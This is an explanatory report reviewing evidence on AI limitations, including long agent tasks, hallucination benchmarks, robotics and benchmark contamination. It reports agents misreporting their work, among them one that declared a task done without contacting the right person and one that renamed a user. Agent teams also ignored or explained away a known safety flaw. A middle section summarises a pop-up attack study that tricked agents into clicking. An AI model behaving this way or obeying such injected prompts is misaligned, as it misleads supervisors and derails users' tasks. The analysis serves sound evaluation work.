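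The first three numeric columns below show error relative to the count, so lower is better. The last column shows how often a participant correctly answered every question about a type of object in a scene.

| | Counting appearances | Counting physical objects | Matching appearances to objects | All questions right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People (average of five) | 0.6 | 0.8 | 2.2 | 96.0% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 20.1 | 27.4 | 33.9 | 13.4% |
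| Qwen3.8-27B | 19.9 | 32.4 | 44.7 | 7.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 22.8 | 36.6 | 52.1 | 3.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 24.9 | 37.7 | 47.8 | 3.4% |

GPT-6 Astra solved nearly all of FrontierMath's hardest tier, so jaggedness isn't just a result of comparing new models' successes with old models' failures. General ability is also a poor guide to performance on these tasks, since a much smaller open model, Qwen3.8-27B, did better on them than Astra.

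The last column makes the gap look larger than it is on individual questions. Each group has about seven questions, and a model with a 75% chance of getting each one right would get all seven right only 13% of the time. The researchers also chose scenes where reflections or glass make counting harder, but where people could work out the answer by looking carefully. Ordinary photographs would probably be easier for the models.

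Lu and colleagues found that higher resolution did little to help models answer every question in a related group correctly, while asking those questions together helped markedly. This suggests that much of the difficulty is in working out which appearances belong to the same object. But the models also made large errors when they only had to count what was visible, so some of the difficulty arises before that step.

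Results on spatial reasoning have improved since early 2025, when *Mind the Gap* (2025) found that 13 models averaged close to random guessing on tasks such as mental rotation and navigation. By September, "only top reasoning models" could solve the spatial tasks in *Understanding Space Is Rocket Science* (2025), according to its full title. In February, *SpatiaLab* (2026) tested models on 1,400 questions about real scenes, covering depth, orientation, size, navigation and other spatial skills. When models had to write their own answers, the best, GPT-5-mini, scored 41%, compared with 65% for people. Scores were about 10 to 25 points higher with multiple choice, so two spatial benchmarks are hard to compare if their formats differ. The human score also shows that many questions were hard or unclear even for people.

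Models now answer from expectation less often on some tasks. GPT-5 correctly counted the pieces in 85% of altered chess and xiangqi positions, nearly twice the score of the best earlier model, but it scored only 5% on animals with an extra leg. That result dates from 2025, so it isn't good evidence of how GPT-6 Astra would do. An easy way to find out would be to test it on a few newly made pictures of seven-legged beetles.

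## Testing whether AI recovers from errors in long tasks

An agent on a long task builds on its own earlier work, so a single mistake can ruin the result unless the agent notices and repairs it. Bengio and colleagues write that agents often lose track of their progress as tasks grow longer, that they cannot reliably deal with unexpected inputs, and that even a simple website pop-up ad can derail an entire task. The four studies they cite (references 147 to 150) all found agents failing at ordinary computer work, but some of them only weakly support these claims.

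### What the cited studies found

Three of the studies concern tasks with many steps. Erdogan, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Plan-and-Act*, trained an agent to use websites. Xu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *TheAgentCompany*, built the simulated software firm that the October update described. Wang, Han and colleagues (2025), in *OdysseyBench*, set office tasks whose details lie scattered through several days of old conversation. (This is a different Wang from the one who led the 2024 study of mazes and maps.)

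| Study | Tasks | Best success rate | People's success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdogan and colleagues | 165 on simulated websites | 58% (Llama 3.3 70B with extra training) | Not measured |
| Xu and colleagues | 175 in a simulated company | 30% (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | Not measured |
| Wang and colleagues, adapted tasks | 300 in office software | 56% (o3) | Not measured |
| Wang and colleagues, new tasks | 302 in office software | 61% (o3) | 91% on a sample |

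Erdogan and colleagues write that agents lose track of what they have done, but only in their introduction, as a reason for building a separate planner. They did not measure how often this happens.

Xu and colleagues ran GPT-4o in two agent systems. OpenHands, which uses a single agent, completed 8.6% of the tasks. OWL RolePlay, in which a main agent hands the web browsing to a second agent, completed 4.0%. The browsing agent often ran out of steps. When the main agent sent it back with a new plan, it often failed to resume where it had stopped, partly because many modern websites keep the same address after a click. The two systems differ in other ways, so the handovers may not explain the whole gap.

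Other agents in the simulated company failed in stranger ways. One asked a colleague whom to meet next, got a name, and declared the task finished without contacting that person. Another could not find the right person in the company chat, so it gave a different user that person's name. The typical failure fell well short of completion. The best agent scored 30.3%, or 39.3% with credit for partly finished work, which implies that it earned only about a quarter of the available points on the tasks it failed.

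Wang and colleagues found that o3 succeeded on 73% of the adapted tasks that used one application, but only 30% of those that used three. Agents overlooked files the user had mentioned, skipped a requested analysis, picked the wrong tool, or started writing a document before reading its source. But most of these tasks take only 3 to 15 steps. The old conversations are also invented, and the assistant in them only pretends to do the work, so the test measures how well an agent finds details in a record, not how well it keeps track of its own progress.

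The human score of 91% is also less certain than it looks, because the published percentages are consistent with a sample of just 35 tasks. o3 may have had an advantage because the researchers used it to filter out unsolvable tasks, though human reviewers later restored some of the tasks it had failed.

### The pop-up finding

In the pop-up study, *Attacking Vision-Language Computer Agents via Pop-ups*, Zhang, Yu and Yang (2024) attacked agents with pop-ups designed to trick them into clicking. Each pop-up repeated the user's own request in a few words, such as "UPDATE USERNAME TO THOMAS", told the agent exactly where to click, and carried a banner that read "OK". An ordinary advertiser wouldn't know what the user had asked for. The researchers added a pop-up at every step where the screen had room for one.

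Five versions of leading 2024 models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, clicked on the pop-up 86% of the time on average. Average task success across the models and set-ups fell from about 35% to about 18%, a relative drop reported in the study as 47%.

Clicking a pop-up in the test only wasted a step, so the pop-ups lowered success mainly by making agents run out of steps. On the web tasks, more than half of which take five steps or fewer, success fell only from 53% to 46%. A real malicious pop-up could do much more harm by installing software or opening another site.

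On the web tasks, tailoring the pop-up to the agent's request made GPT-4o much more likely to click. It clicked 62% of the time when the pop-up repeated the request, 8% when the attacker had to guess the request from the screen, and 1% when the pop-up was a fake virus warning. On desktop tasks, though, GPT-4 Turbo clicked the virus warning 90% of the time when it worked from screenshots alone. Labelling the original pop-up as an advertisement lowered that agent's click rate from 93% to 67%.

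The simulated company provides better evidence for the claim about a *simple* pop-up. A harmless welcome message on a file-sharing site there stopped the OpenHands agent, which reads pages as text and failed to click the "x". OWL RolePlay, which processes the page as an image, had less trouble. So an ordinary pop-up could block a task, but partly because of how the agent processed the page. Both results come from older models and are weak evidence about agents in December 2026.

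### How small errors add up

Suppose each step of a task goes wrong with probability *e*, and the agent repairs a slip with probability *r*. A step then does lasting damage with probability *e*(1 − *r*), and a task of *n* steps succeeds with probability

(1 − *e*(1 − *r*))ⁿ

The table shows the result when 2% of steps go wrong.

| Share of slips repaired | 10 steps | 50 steps | 100 steps | 500 steps |
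|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82% | 36% | 13% | Under 0.01% |
| Half | 90% | 61% | 37% | 0.7% |
| Nine in ten | 98% | 90% | 82% | 37% |
| 99 in 100 | 99.8% | 99% | 98% | 90% |

An agent that corrects none of its errors completes tasks of about 34 steps half the time. If it corrects nine in ten, it completes tasks of about 346 steps at the same rate. Making a tenth as many errors would have the same effect, so a developer can work on either preventing errors or correcting them.

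In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) use the version of this formula without repair to argue that single-step tests can hide progress. A seemingly tiny rise in accuracy per step, from 99% to 99.9%, lengthens the task that a model completes half the time from 69 steps to 693.

The formula rests on strong assumptions: every step is equally risky, a slip at one step does not change the risk at the next, an unrepaired slip always ruins the task, and a repair takes no time and does no new damage.

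### When one mistake leads to another

Sinha and colleagues tested the assumption that steps are independent, using a task that needs no planning. They gave each model a list of five-letter words, each with a number from −99 to 99. At every turn the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. Nearly all the models got the first turn right almost every time, but even the best one in this experiment, Qwen3-32B, completed 15 turns without a mistake less than half the time. A constant error rate would have to be about 4.5% per turn to produce that result, which is too high to match the nearly perfect first turn.

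Some of the decline came from the growing length of the conversation. To test whether mistakes also contributed, the researchers rewrote the conversation history so that a chosen share of the model's earlier answers was wrong. They scored only whether the model updated the total correctly at turn 100, so an inherited wrong total did not count as an error. Models became less accurate as the history contained more mistakes. Some much larger models, such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, were nearly perfect at turn 100 with a correct history but still became less accurate when it contained errors.

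This effect, which the researchers call *self-conditioning*, did not appear in Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering. Their accuracy stayed stable even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may have trained these models to produce the right answer instead of continuing a pattern, or that the models ignored their earlier answers. Most leading agents now use reasoning models, so the simple form of this problem may matter less than it did, though an agent cannot always ignore earlier work that it has to build on.

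In the same study, GPT-5 could add up 2,176 numbers in one turn with at least 80% success, which would mean about one error in 10,000 steps under the formula. On OdysseyBench's office tasks, which averaged about ten steps, it succeeded 54% to 56% of the time, or roughly one fatal error in 17 steps. The difficulty of individual steps caused most of its failures on the office tasks, and the number of steps mattered much less.

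Researchers disagree about whether the risk of failure rises or falls during real tasks. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Toby Ord proposed that the risk stays constant, which would make the task length at which agents succeed 80% of the time about a third of the length at which they succeed 50% of the time. Kwa and colleagues found that the fraction was between a sixth and a quarter. In February 2026, Ord concluded that the risk declines as a task goes on.

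*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that METR's curves can't support that conclusion. Suppose half of all tasks carry a 1% risk of failure at each step and the other half carry a 10% risk. The average risk starts at 5.5%. After 20 steps, most attempts at the harder tasks have failed, so the average risk among the remaining attempts is about 2.2%. Agents appear to become more reliable as they go, even though the risk within each task never changed.

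If the risk of failure were constant throughout a task, two attempts at the same one-hour task would both succeed about as often as one attempt at a two-hour task. For the five strongest models in METR's original data, Zhao found that both attempts succeeded more often than that, typically as often as one attempt at a task about 1.3 times as long. This suggests that the risk rises during a task, or that long tasks are harder for AI than the time they take people would imply. In METR's newer data, the pattern was no longer clear when Zhao used only tasks on which METR had timed people, so the question remains open.

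### A direct test of recovery

A final score doesn't separate an agent that made no mistakes from one that made several and fixed them. Inserting a known fault does:

1. Choose a task that the agent usually completes, and save its state halfway through.
2. Make two copies. Leave one alone and put a single fault in the other, such as a wrong figure in a spreadsheet, a renamed file or an unexpected pop-up.
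3. Have the agent finish each copy many times.
4. For the faulty copy, record separately whether the agent notices the fault, finds its cause, repairs it and mentions it in its final message.
5. For the clean copy, record how often the agent "repairs" something that was not broken.
6. Repeat the test with faults that cause an error message and faults that don't, and with faults in the agent's own work and in other people's.

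The comparison gives a rough estimate of *r*. Both copies have the same steps left, so the success rate with the fault should equal *r* times the rate without it. For example, if the agent finished 80 of 100 clean copies and 48 of 100 faulty ones, the estimate would be 48/80, or 60%, give or take about 14 percentage points.

Errors that give an agent no clear sign of failure deserve the most attention. Kwa and colleagues read through failed attempts and found that newer models adapted to mistakes much better than a 2023 version of GPT-4, which tended to repeat actions that had not worked. But agents still struggled when they lacked clear feedback or had to seek out information.

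Scoring the final message separately from the repair is also worthwhile. The agent that renamed a user might have passed an automatic check, but to report honestly, it would have had to tell its supervisor that it never found the right person.

Faults in the agent's own work are harder to insert convincingly. Sinha and colleagues altered the answers of models that showed their reasoning, but the new answers no longer matched the reasoning, which might have confused the models. When the researchers used a program to generate matching reasoning, accuracy still fell. Zhao recommends running the same task many times at each of several lengths and adding faults, which could show whether agents fail because the task is hard, because mistakes lead to more mistakes, or because the agents recover badly.

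### Memory, plans and checkpoints

An agent can keep its whole history, retrieve parts of it or work from a summary. Wang and colleagues compared these options with GPT-4o on their 302 new tasks. GPT-4o completed 52% with the full conversation (about 6,700 tokens), 56% with summaries (about 1,360 tokens) and 39% with 50 individual lines retrieved by search. The four-point gain from summaries is only 13 tasks and could be due to chance, and on the 300 adapted tasks, summaries did no better than the full history. The safer conclusion is that a good summary can work as well as a much longer record, while isolated lines lose too much context.

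Shorter histories may also limit self-conditioning. Sinha and colleagues found that removing old turns reduced self-conditioning in models that don't reason before answering. Asking these models to check their own answers helped only partly.

A plan can also serve as memory. In Erdogan and colleagues' system, one model writes the plan and another carries it out. If the task is to follow the top contributor to a software project, the first plan cannot include that person's name. Once the agent has opened the list of contributors, the planner writes the name into the remaining steps. Updating the plan after every action raised the number of tasks completed from 72 to 89 out of 165. Some of the gain may come from the extra training the planner had also received on examples of replanning. Replanning after every action is also slow. Planning can even hurt performance, as when a planner without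 special training lowered a trained agent's success rate from 37% to 24%.

Checkpoints limit how much work a mistake can spoil. An agent that has a 2% error rate per step and does not repair its mistakes will finish the 100-step task 13% of the time. If the task is divided into ten equal stages with a perfect test after each, an agent that can redo a failed stage once will finish 71% of the time, and one that can redo it twice will finish 94% of the time. These figures assume that each retry is independent of earlier attempts. METR's agents tended to succeed or fail consistently on a given task, so real gains would be smaller. Retrying works best against random slips, and an agent that misunderstood the task needs new information.

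### Why teams of agents left problems alone

*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) tested whether adding a second agent as a reviewer helps catch mistakes, using five Claude models. In one task, agents had to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The goals were to catch at least 95% of cases and to keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient. No program could meet both goals, because even a perfect one that caught enough cases would cost about $1,445 per patient, so the agents had to choose between safety and the cost target.

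In one condition, a single agent did the whole job. In the other, a manager agent divided it among eight programmer agents that could not message one another. With Claude Mythos Preview, the team's program caught fewer sepsis cases than the single agent's, by 59 percentage points. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, about 5 for Opus 4.1, and 1 for Sonnet 4.6. On a second task, building a news recommender that was supposed to avoid misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, and the other models had gaps of 12 to 17. A model's results when it works alone, or even in a team on another task, are therefore a poor guide to how a team of its copies will behave.

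The researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.6 read the records of each run. Teams of Mythos Preview agents were less likely than a single agent to run the finished program on real data and less likely to discover that it missed patients. When they did discover the problem, they were less likely to try to fix it. Some agents passed it to another agent, explained it away or ignored it. Srinivasan and colleagues call this *diffusion of responsibility*, a term from research on why bystanders fail to help in emergencies.

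Across all five models, the single agent's safety score was 24 points higher than the team's. The gap fell to 18 points after accounting for whether any agent had tested the program, to 17 after also accounting for whether any had discovered the harm, and to 4 after also accounting for whether any had tried to fix it. This suggests that an automatic test isn't enough if nobody has the job of acting on a bad result.

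The labels may be biased because the model that labelled the records had access to each run's outcome. Although it had to support its labels with exact quotations, it may have searched more thoroughly for attempted fixes in runs that went well. On the news task, these behaviours consistently explained part of the gap only for Opus 4.7.

Review did not reliably help, whether each programmer had a separate reviewer, programmers reviewed one another, or the manager reviewed the work. Telling reviewers to consider the safety of the whole system did not reliably help either. A group chat helped some models a little.

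| Change to the sepsis team | Gain in safety score over the basic team |
|---|---|
| Group chat | 13 points (not statistically significant) |
| Written safety specification from the manager | 15 points |
| One programmer as safety lead, free to change any file | 26 points |
| Safety lead and written specification | 32 points |

The safety lead worked mainly by getting agents to test the program and fix the problems they found. The written specification had little effect on how often they did this, but it seems to have made them more cautious in their own parts of the work. Using both was also the most reliable change on the news task, although it only partly closed the gap for Opus 4.6.

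The goals conflicted by design, so a team that missed more patients also saved more money. The low safety scores therefore reflect poor choices as well as mistakes, which makes the study weaker evidence about ordinary software bugs. It also covers only Anthropic's models. Still, it gives developers a good reason to make one agent responsible for the finished product and to check that the agent uses its authority.

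### Whether AI can now carry out multi-day projects

Time horizons at 50% success grew from two working days to about a week during 2026, so the statement that AI cannot independently carry out multi-day projects no longer holds for software work with checkable answers. OpenAI's agents also spent several days on their Navier–Stokes proof, although thousands of them shared the work.

The limit still holds for anyone who needs reliable results. Suppose a five-day project consists of five equally risky days, and a serious mistake on any of them ruins it. An agent needs to avoid such a mistake on each day 87% of the time to finish half of these projects, and 99% of the time to finish 95%. If a person or a good test checked the work each evening, that requirement would be lower, but the agent would no longer be working independently.

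Agents have more trouble with projects that give them no sign that they have gone wrong. A bad research question may produce no error message, unlike a program crash, which can produce one within seconds. The agents that had six days to do their own research, for example, kept pursuing weak hypotheses.

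## Testing factual reliability, languages and physical tasks

No error message appears when an AI model makes up a fact, so a user who can't check it may never find out. Bengio and colleagues write that AI could not, with very high reliability, avoid *hallucinations*, which are false statements a model presents as fact. They also describe weaknesses in handling irrelevant details, languages other than English and physical work.

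### Counting wrong answers and refusals

A test of factual reliability has to distinguish wrong answers from admissions that the model doesn't know. SimpleQA Verified, which Haas and colleagues at Google published in 2025, has 1,000 questions with short, definite answers such as a name or a date. It is a cleaned-up version of an OpenAI test that had some wrong answers and near-duplicate questions. A grading model marks each response as correct, incorrect or not attempted.

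The main score, F1, combines the share of all questions that a model gets right with the share of its attempts that are right. If a model attempts A of N questions and gets c right, F1 = 2c/(N + A). A model that attempts 80 of 100 questions and gets 54 right scores 108/180, or 60%. F1 still rewards some guessing, because one more attempt raises the score on average if its chance of being right is more than half the current F1, or 30% in this example.

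Scoring by accuracy alone rewards guessing. Artificial Analysis (2025) argued that this gives models and the companies that train them an incentive to attempt every question. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes the firm's own test, which penalises wrong answers. An AI agent wrote the original 6,000 questions from authoritative sources in fields such as law, health and software engineering, and dropped those that were too easy for leading models. Models take the test without web access or other tools, under instructions to answer only if they are confident.

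One question asks for the heating value of coal coke in particular units, to one decimal place. The right answer is 24.8, "25" counts as partly correct and "28.0" as incorrect. The test then reports two measures:

- The *net score* is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of incorrect ones. A guess raises it on average only if the guess is more likely right than wrong.
- The *hallucination rate* is the number of incorrect answers divided by all questions that the model did not answer correctly, including those it declined or got partly right.

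Suppose a model answers 50 of 100 questions correctly, 10 incorrectly and 5 partly correctly, and declines 35. Its net score is 40. Its hallucination rate is 20%, because it gave wrong answers to 10 of the 50 questions it didn't answer correctly. But only about 15% of the answers it gave (10 of 65) were wrong. People easily confuse these percentages. Vice had to explain that Gemini 3 Flash's 91% hallucination rate did not mean 91% of its answers were false.

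### How a model can know more and guess more

In autumn 2026, Artificial Analysis measured hallucination rates of 4% for Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon, 50% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra. Some models guess even more often. Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, 68%, but its net score is 46, so it must have answered 22% of the questions incorrectly, or 69% of those it did not get right.

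The same arithmetic gives a fuller picture of three leading models:

| Model | Correct | Incorrect | Declined or partly correct | Hallucination rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59% | 5% | 37% | 11% | 54 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65% | 17% | 17% | 50% | 48 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 22% | 10% | 69% | 46 |

Fable 5.1 gives the most correct answers of the three models and also the most false ones, because it attempts nearly every question. Carbon is the better choice if a wrong answer does more than about half as much harm as a right answer does good. A wrong drug dose probably does that much harm, but a bad idea in a list that somebody will check anyway probably does not.

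Argon, with its 4% hallucination rate, answered fewer than half the questions correctly. This follows from its net score, which was not among the top three and so can't have been above 46. A model that declined every question would have a hallucination rate of 0%. In an earlier version of the ranking, Artificial Analysis found the lowest rate, 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model that presumably declined almost everything it didn't know.

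A low hallucination rate also doesn't mean that a model's answers are trustworthy. In 2025, GPT-5 had an accuracy of 39% and a hallucination rate of 81%, while Claude 4.5 Haiku had 16% and 26%. GPT-5 therefore answered about 49% of all questions incorrectly and Haiku about 22%, but Haiku's figure was lower because it answered far fewer questions. Leaving aside partly correct answers, 58% of the answers it gave were wrong, compared with 56% of GPT-5's.

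The rate can even rise when a model has only improved. If a model gets 40 of 100 questions right, gets 20 wrong and declines 40, its rate is 20/60, or 33%. If it then learns the answers to 20 of the questions it used to decline, it still makes 20 false statements, but its rate rises to 20/40, or 50%. Comparing two versions of a model therefore requires the percentage of incorrect answers as well as the rate.

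Companies can make a model guess less without giving it more knowledge. Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro had almost the same accuracy, 56% and 55%, in an earlier ranking by Artificial Analysis. But the newer model's hallucination rate was 38 percentage points lower, according to The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*.

The best models have improved a great deal on this test. In November 2025 the highest net score was 4.8, and only three of the 36 models scored above zero. Carbon scored 54 on version 1.1, which is harder because it removed the questions that most models had learned to answer. Version 1.1 has 3,000 questions, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*.

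None of these rates predicts how often a chatbot will be wrong in ordinary use, where questions are usually easier and the model can often search the web. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's launch page for GPT-6 Astra first gave a hallucination rate of 4.2% and then, within hours, 2%. On AA-Omniscience, the same model's rate was about 50%. The launch-page and AA-Omniscience figures can both be right if they come from different questions and denominators, so a hallucination percentage is of little use unless both are known. The Safety Report's statement that AI cannot avoid false statements with *very high* reliability still holds for hard factual questions without web access.

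### Irrelevant details in mathematics problems

Mirzadeh and colleagues tested how models handle irrelevant information in *GSM-Symbolic* (2024). They took school-level word problems and added a detail that sounds relevant but doesn't change the answer. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. He has 44 + 58 + 88 = 190 kiwis. Some models subtracted the five small ones and answered 185.

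Every model lost accuracy, and the worst affected lost about 65 percentage points. OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model, lost less than most, but its accuracy still fell by more than 15 points on problems that a careful child could solve. This may be because models match problems to familiar patterns, in which the numbers given are usually needed. But people also tend to assume that every detail in an exam question matters, so testing people on the same problems would help show how strange the mistake is.

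These results are from 2024, and we can't tell from the mathematical successes of 2026 whether the weakness remains, because olympiad problems and open conjectures rarely include misleading details. The meaningless counting tokens raised GPT-6 Astra's mathematics score, so extra text doesn't always hurt performance, but those tokens are obviously not part of the problem.

Rerunning the experiment on a current model would take little effort. A tester could write new problems in three versions: with no extra detail, with an irrelevant detail, and with a similar detail that changes the answer. The last version matters because a model could otherwise succeed by ignoring every unusual clause.

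The test would need a few hundred problems, since leading models make few mistakes at this level. Suppose a model solves 97 of 100 plain problems but 91 when the irrelevant detail is added, because seven answers change from right to wrong and one changes from wrong to right. If the detail had no effect, eight changes would still split seven to one or more unevenly, in either direction, about 7% of the time by chance, so a six-point drop on 100 problems would be only weak evidence that the detail distracts the model.

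### Separating language from cultural knowledge

Bengio and colleagues cite two main studies on languages and cultures. *MEGAVERSE* (Ahuja and colleagues, 2024) compared models on 22 sets of tasks that together cover 83 languages. The models did much worse in languages that don't use the Latin alphabet and in those with little digital text. Larger models did better than smaller ones, particularly in the languages with less text. The researchers also found signs that several models had been trained on some of the test data, so some scores may be too high.

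*BLEnD* (Myung et al., 2024) tested everyday knowledge about 16 countries and regions, such as which spices people use and which sports children play at school. The Safety Report's scores of 79% for the United States and 12% for Ethiopia come from this paper. Such answers are hard to find in an encyclopedia because people rarely write down what everyone around them knows.

A gap like this can have two causes. The model may not know what Ethiopians eat on a birthday, or it may know but fail to understand or answer the question in Amharic. Asking each question in both English and the local language helps to separate these causes. Myung and colleagues did this and found that models did better in English for cultures whose languages have little digital text, so some of the failure was due to the language. For cultures with widely written languages, models did better in the local language, perhaps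 because more of the relevant text is in that language.

Both studies tested models that are now more than two years old. Larger models did better in the weaker languages, so the gap has probably narrowed since then, and the 12% shouldn't be quoted as a current score. Newer general rankings give little indication of how much the gap has narrowed. Artificial Analysis' main index is primarily in English, so a model can top it without doing well in any other language.

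The firm's separate multilingual index covers 16 languages, including Swahili, Yoruba and Burmese but not Amharic. It uses about 400 multiple-choice questions per language. At a score of 90%, the standard error for one language is about 1.5 points, so the test can detect only large gaps. Its questions are also easier than *BLEnD*'s short-answer ones, because a model choosing among four options can recognise a correct answer it couldn't have produced. An average over 16 languages can hide a poor result in one, so a hospital in Lagos should check the Yoruba score and then test the model on questions its patients ask.

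### From words to movements

A *vision-language-action* (VLA) model turns camera images and a spoken or written instruction into motor commands for a robot. After each small movement, the camera takes a new picture and the model generates the next command. The approach became prominent in July 2023, when Google trained a multimodal language model, RT-2, to generate robot actions directly. According to Understanding AI, RT-2 had billions of parameters, compared with 35 million for its predecessor, and handled new objects and instructions better.

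In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues wrote that the best vision-language-action (VLA) models could follow an instruction such as "clean the kitchen" in an unfamiliar but controlled setting. The models still had trouble with unusual shapes and unexpected events, and they could not yet do useful household work.

By November, general-purpose models not built for robotics could also control a simulated humanoid robot. In Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), each model wrote code to control a simulated Unitree G1, which has 29 joints and three-fingered hands. The model practised each of ten tasks five times and could keep its notes and code. It then attempted each task in ten scenes with new rooms, lighting and layouts.

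GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of its 100 attempts, Claude Fable 5.2 in 43 and GPT-6.2 Sol in 41. Astra succeeded in every attempt at playing a toy piano, adding on an abacus and fitting a part onto a cart. In every attempt, every model walked the robot to its goal without disturbing a package. On the remaining tasks, Astra succeeded in 21 of 60 attempts.

The models did very poorly at housework. In 90 attempts between them, they put only five dishes in the dishwasher rack and no laundry in the washing machine. Astra therefore succeeded in at most five of its 20 attempts at these two chores. The overall figure of 61% depends heavily on the choice of tasks, and a test of only such chores would have produced a score close to zero.

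Another simulated test showed a similar gap between understanding a task and doing it. In RoboColiseum, four general-purpose models beat specialised robot models at following instructions and understanding space, but all four trailed a specialised model called Paimon at manipulation tasks such as opening doors and pouring. 新智元, a Chinese technology outlet, reported the results in *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4*. One model recognised a pot but gripped it badly, then lifted it properly when prompted to use the handles.

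RoboColiseum also tested which parts of the control system mattered by removing some of them. Without feedback on how far a movement had missed its target, success at following instructions fell from 90% to 80%, and the average time rose from about 33 minutes to 58. Without a record of earlier steps, the system put a block into a box in two of four layouts instead of all four. In both failures, it picked up the block but then kept repeating the same unsuccessful movement.

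Progress is fast, though. *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026), by Playground, a company that ranks robot-control systems, follows five benchmarks. In November 2026, the best system succeeded at least four times in five on 43% of the tasks, up from 25% three months earlier and 17% a year before that. Language models held the top two places in Playground's ranking, ahead of all specialised systems. This does not necessarily contradict Paimon's lead in RoboColiseum, because an overall ranking can favour a general model that still loses at manipulation.

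### The Mercedes-Benz trial and the home

The strongest result outside a laboratory comes from *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026), which introduced Google DeepMind's newest vision-language-action (VLA) model on 10 November. In a trial on Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany, a humanoid robot took metal brackets from bulk bins and placed them in containers in the order needed on the line, with a 96% success rate. One model kept track of the workflow, and Gemini Robotics 2.5 moved the arms and hands.

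Google did not disclose how many attempts there were, how long the trial lasted or how fast the robot worked, according to 凤凰网's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026), a report by a Chinese news site. The fewer the attempts, the less certain the success rate. With 48 successes in 50, the true rate could plausibly be from about 87% to 99%, but with 960 in 1,000 it would be between about 95% and 97%. It is also unclear whether a success means one bracket or a full container. If it means one bracket and the errors are independent, the robot would fill a container of ten correctly only 66% of the time.

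The 96% is not directly comparable with Astra's 61%, because the factory robot was real and repeated one kind of job using a model trained for robotics, while Astra controlled a simulated robot in ten different tasks. The factory result still weakens the Safety Report's broader wording, which gives housework as an example of "useful tasks involving robotics" that AI cannot perform. Sorting parts for a car factory is also useful, at least if the robot is fast enough and somebody can catch its errors.

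Neither result shows that a robot could do household chores. A factory can keep its bins in the same places and limit the robot to a few rigid parts, while a home has wet plates, tangled clothes, poor light and people who move things. Success rates varied widely even in Google's own results on single tasks. Gemini Robotics 2.5 closed a toolbox lid 93% of the time, moved a hanging cup to a table 75% of the time and swept rubbish into a dustpan 52% of the time, according to 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026). These are big gains over the previous model's 0%, 29% and 0%, but a 52% success rate at sweeping is probably too low for most households.

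Even a 96% success rate would often be too low, because a full load of dishes gives a robot many chances to make a mistake, and a mistake can mean broken glass. A convincing test would have robots complete whole chores in ordinary homes they had never seen. It would record how long each chore took, what the robot damaged and how often a person had to step in.

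## Telling whether a test score carries over to real work

The evaluation gap that Bengio and colleagues warn about comes partly from contamination, partly from tests that measure the wrong thing, and partly from tasks that are tidier than real jobs. Models may also recognise a test and behave differently. SWE-bench Verified, the software benchmark in the Safety Report's main chart of AI progress, is a good example because researchers have examined both its tests and the code that passes them.

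### How a bug report becomes a score

Each of the benchmark's 500 tasks comes from one of 12 public software projects written in Python. In each case, somebody reported a problem (an *issue*), a developer wrote a change to the code (a *patch*), and the project's maintainers accepted it into the project (*merged* it). In one issue, somebody reported that Django, a framework for building websites, makes a needless database query when a person tries to log in without a username. The merged patch adds two lines that stop the login early if the username or password is missing.

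The model gets the text of the issue and the code from before the fix, and writes its own patch. A program then runs two sets of tests that the model hasn't seen. One set fails on the old code and should pass once the issue is fixed. The other passes on the old code and should still pass if the patch hasn't broken anything. The model solves the task only if every test passes.

The best score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months before February 2026, according to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). Scores also depend on the tools used with the model. Brand and Denain (2025), in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, report that custom tools raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score from 62.3% to 70.2%. They measured a score of 33% for DeepSeek's R1-0528 with their own tools, while DeepSeek had reported 57.6%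 with different ones. A buyer comparing two published scores may therefore be comparing the tools more than the models.

### Answers in the training data

The projects are public and half of the issues date from 2020 or earlier, so recent models have probably trained on many of the fixes. OpenAI checked this by having GPT-5 question three other models about each task. GPT-5.2 produced the merged fix for the login problem, including its exact condition, when given part of the sentence that describes the problem. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted word for word a comment from the code that another patch had removed. Gemini 3 Flash gave details of a third problem and its fix from the task's ID alone.

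The last example is the most convincing because nobody can deduce a bug from an ID number, whereas a good programmer could work out the login fix from the description.

OpenAI doesn't say how many tasks each model had memorised, so these examples don't show how much contamination raised the scores. A better clue is that GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the hidden tests require a setting called "edit_only", which the issue doesn't explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2 recalled in its chain of thought that Django had added this setting around version 4.1. The 31 tasks are worth 6.2 percentage points, slightly more than the best score rose over those six months. Some of these successes may have been good guesses, but a company whose code has never been public shouldn't expect similar successes on its own code.

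### Tests that reject good code

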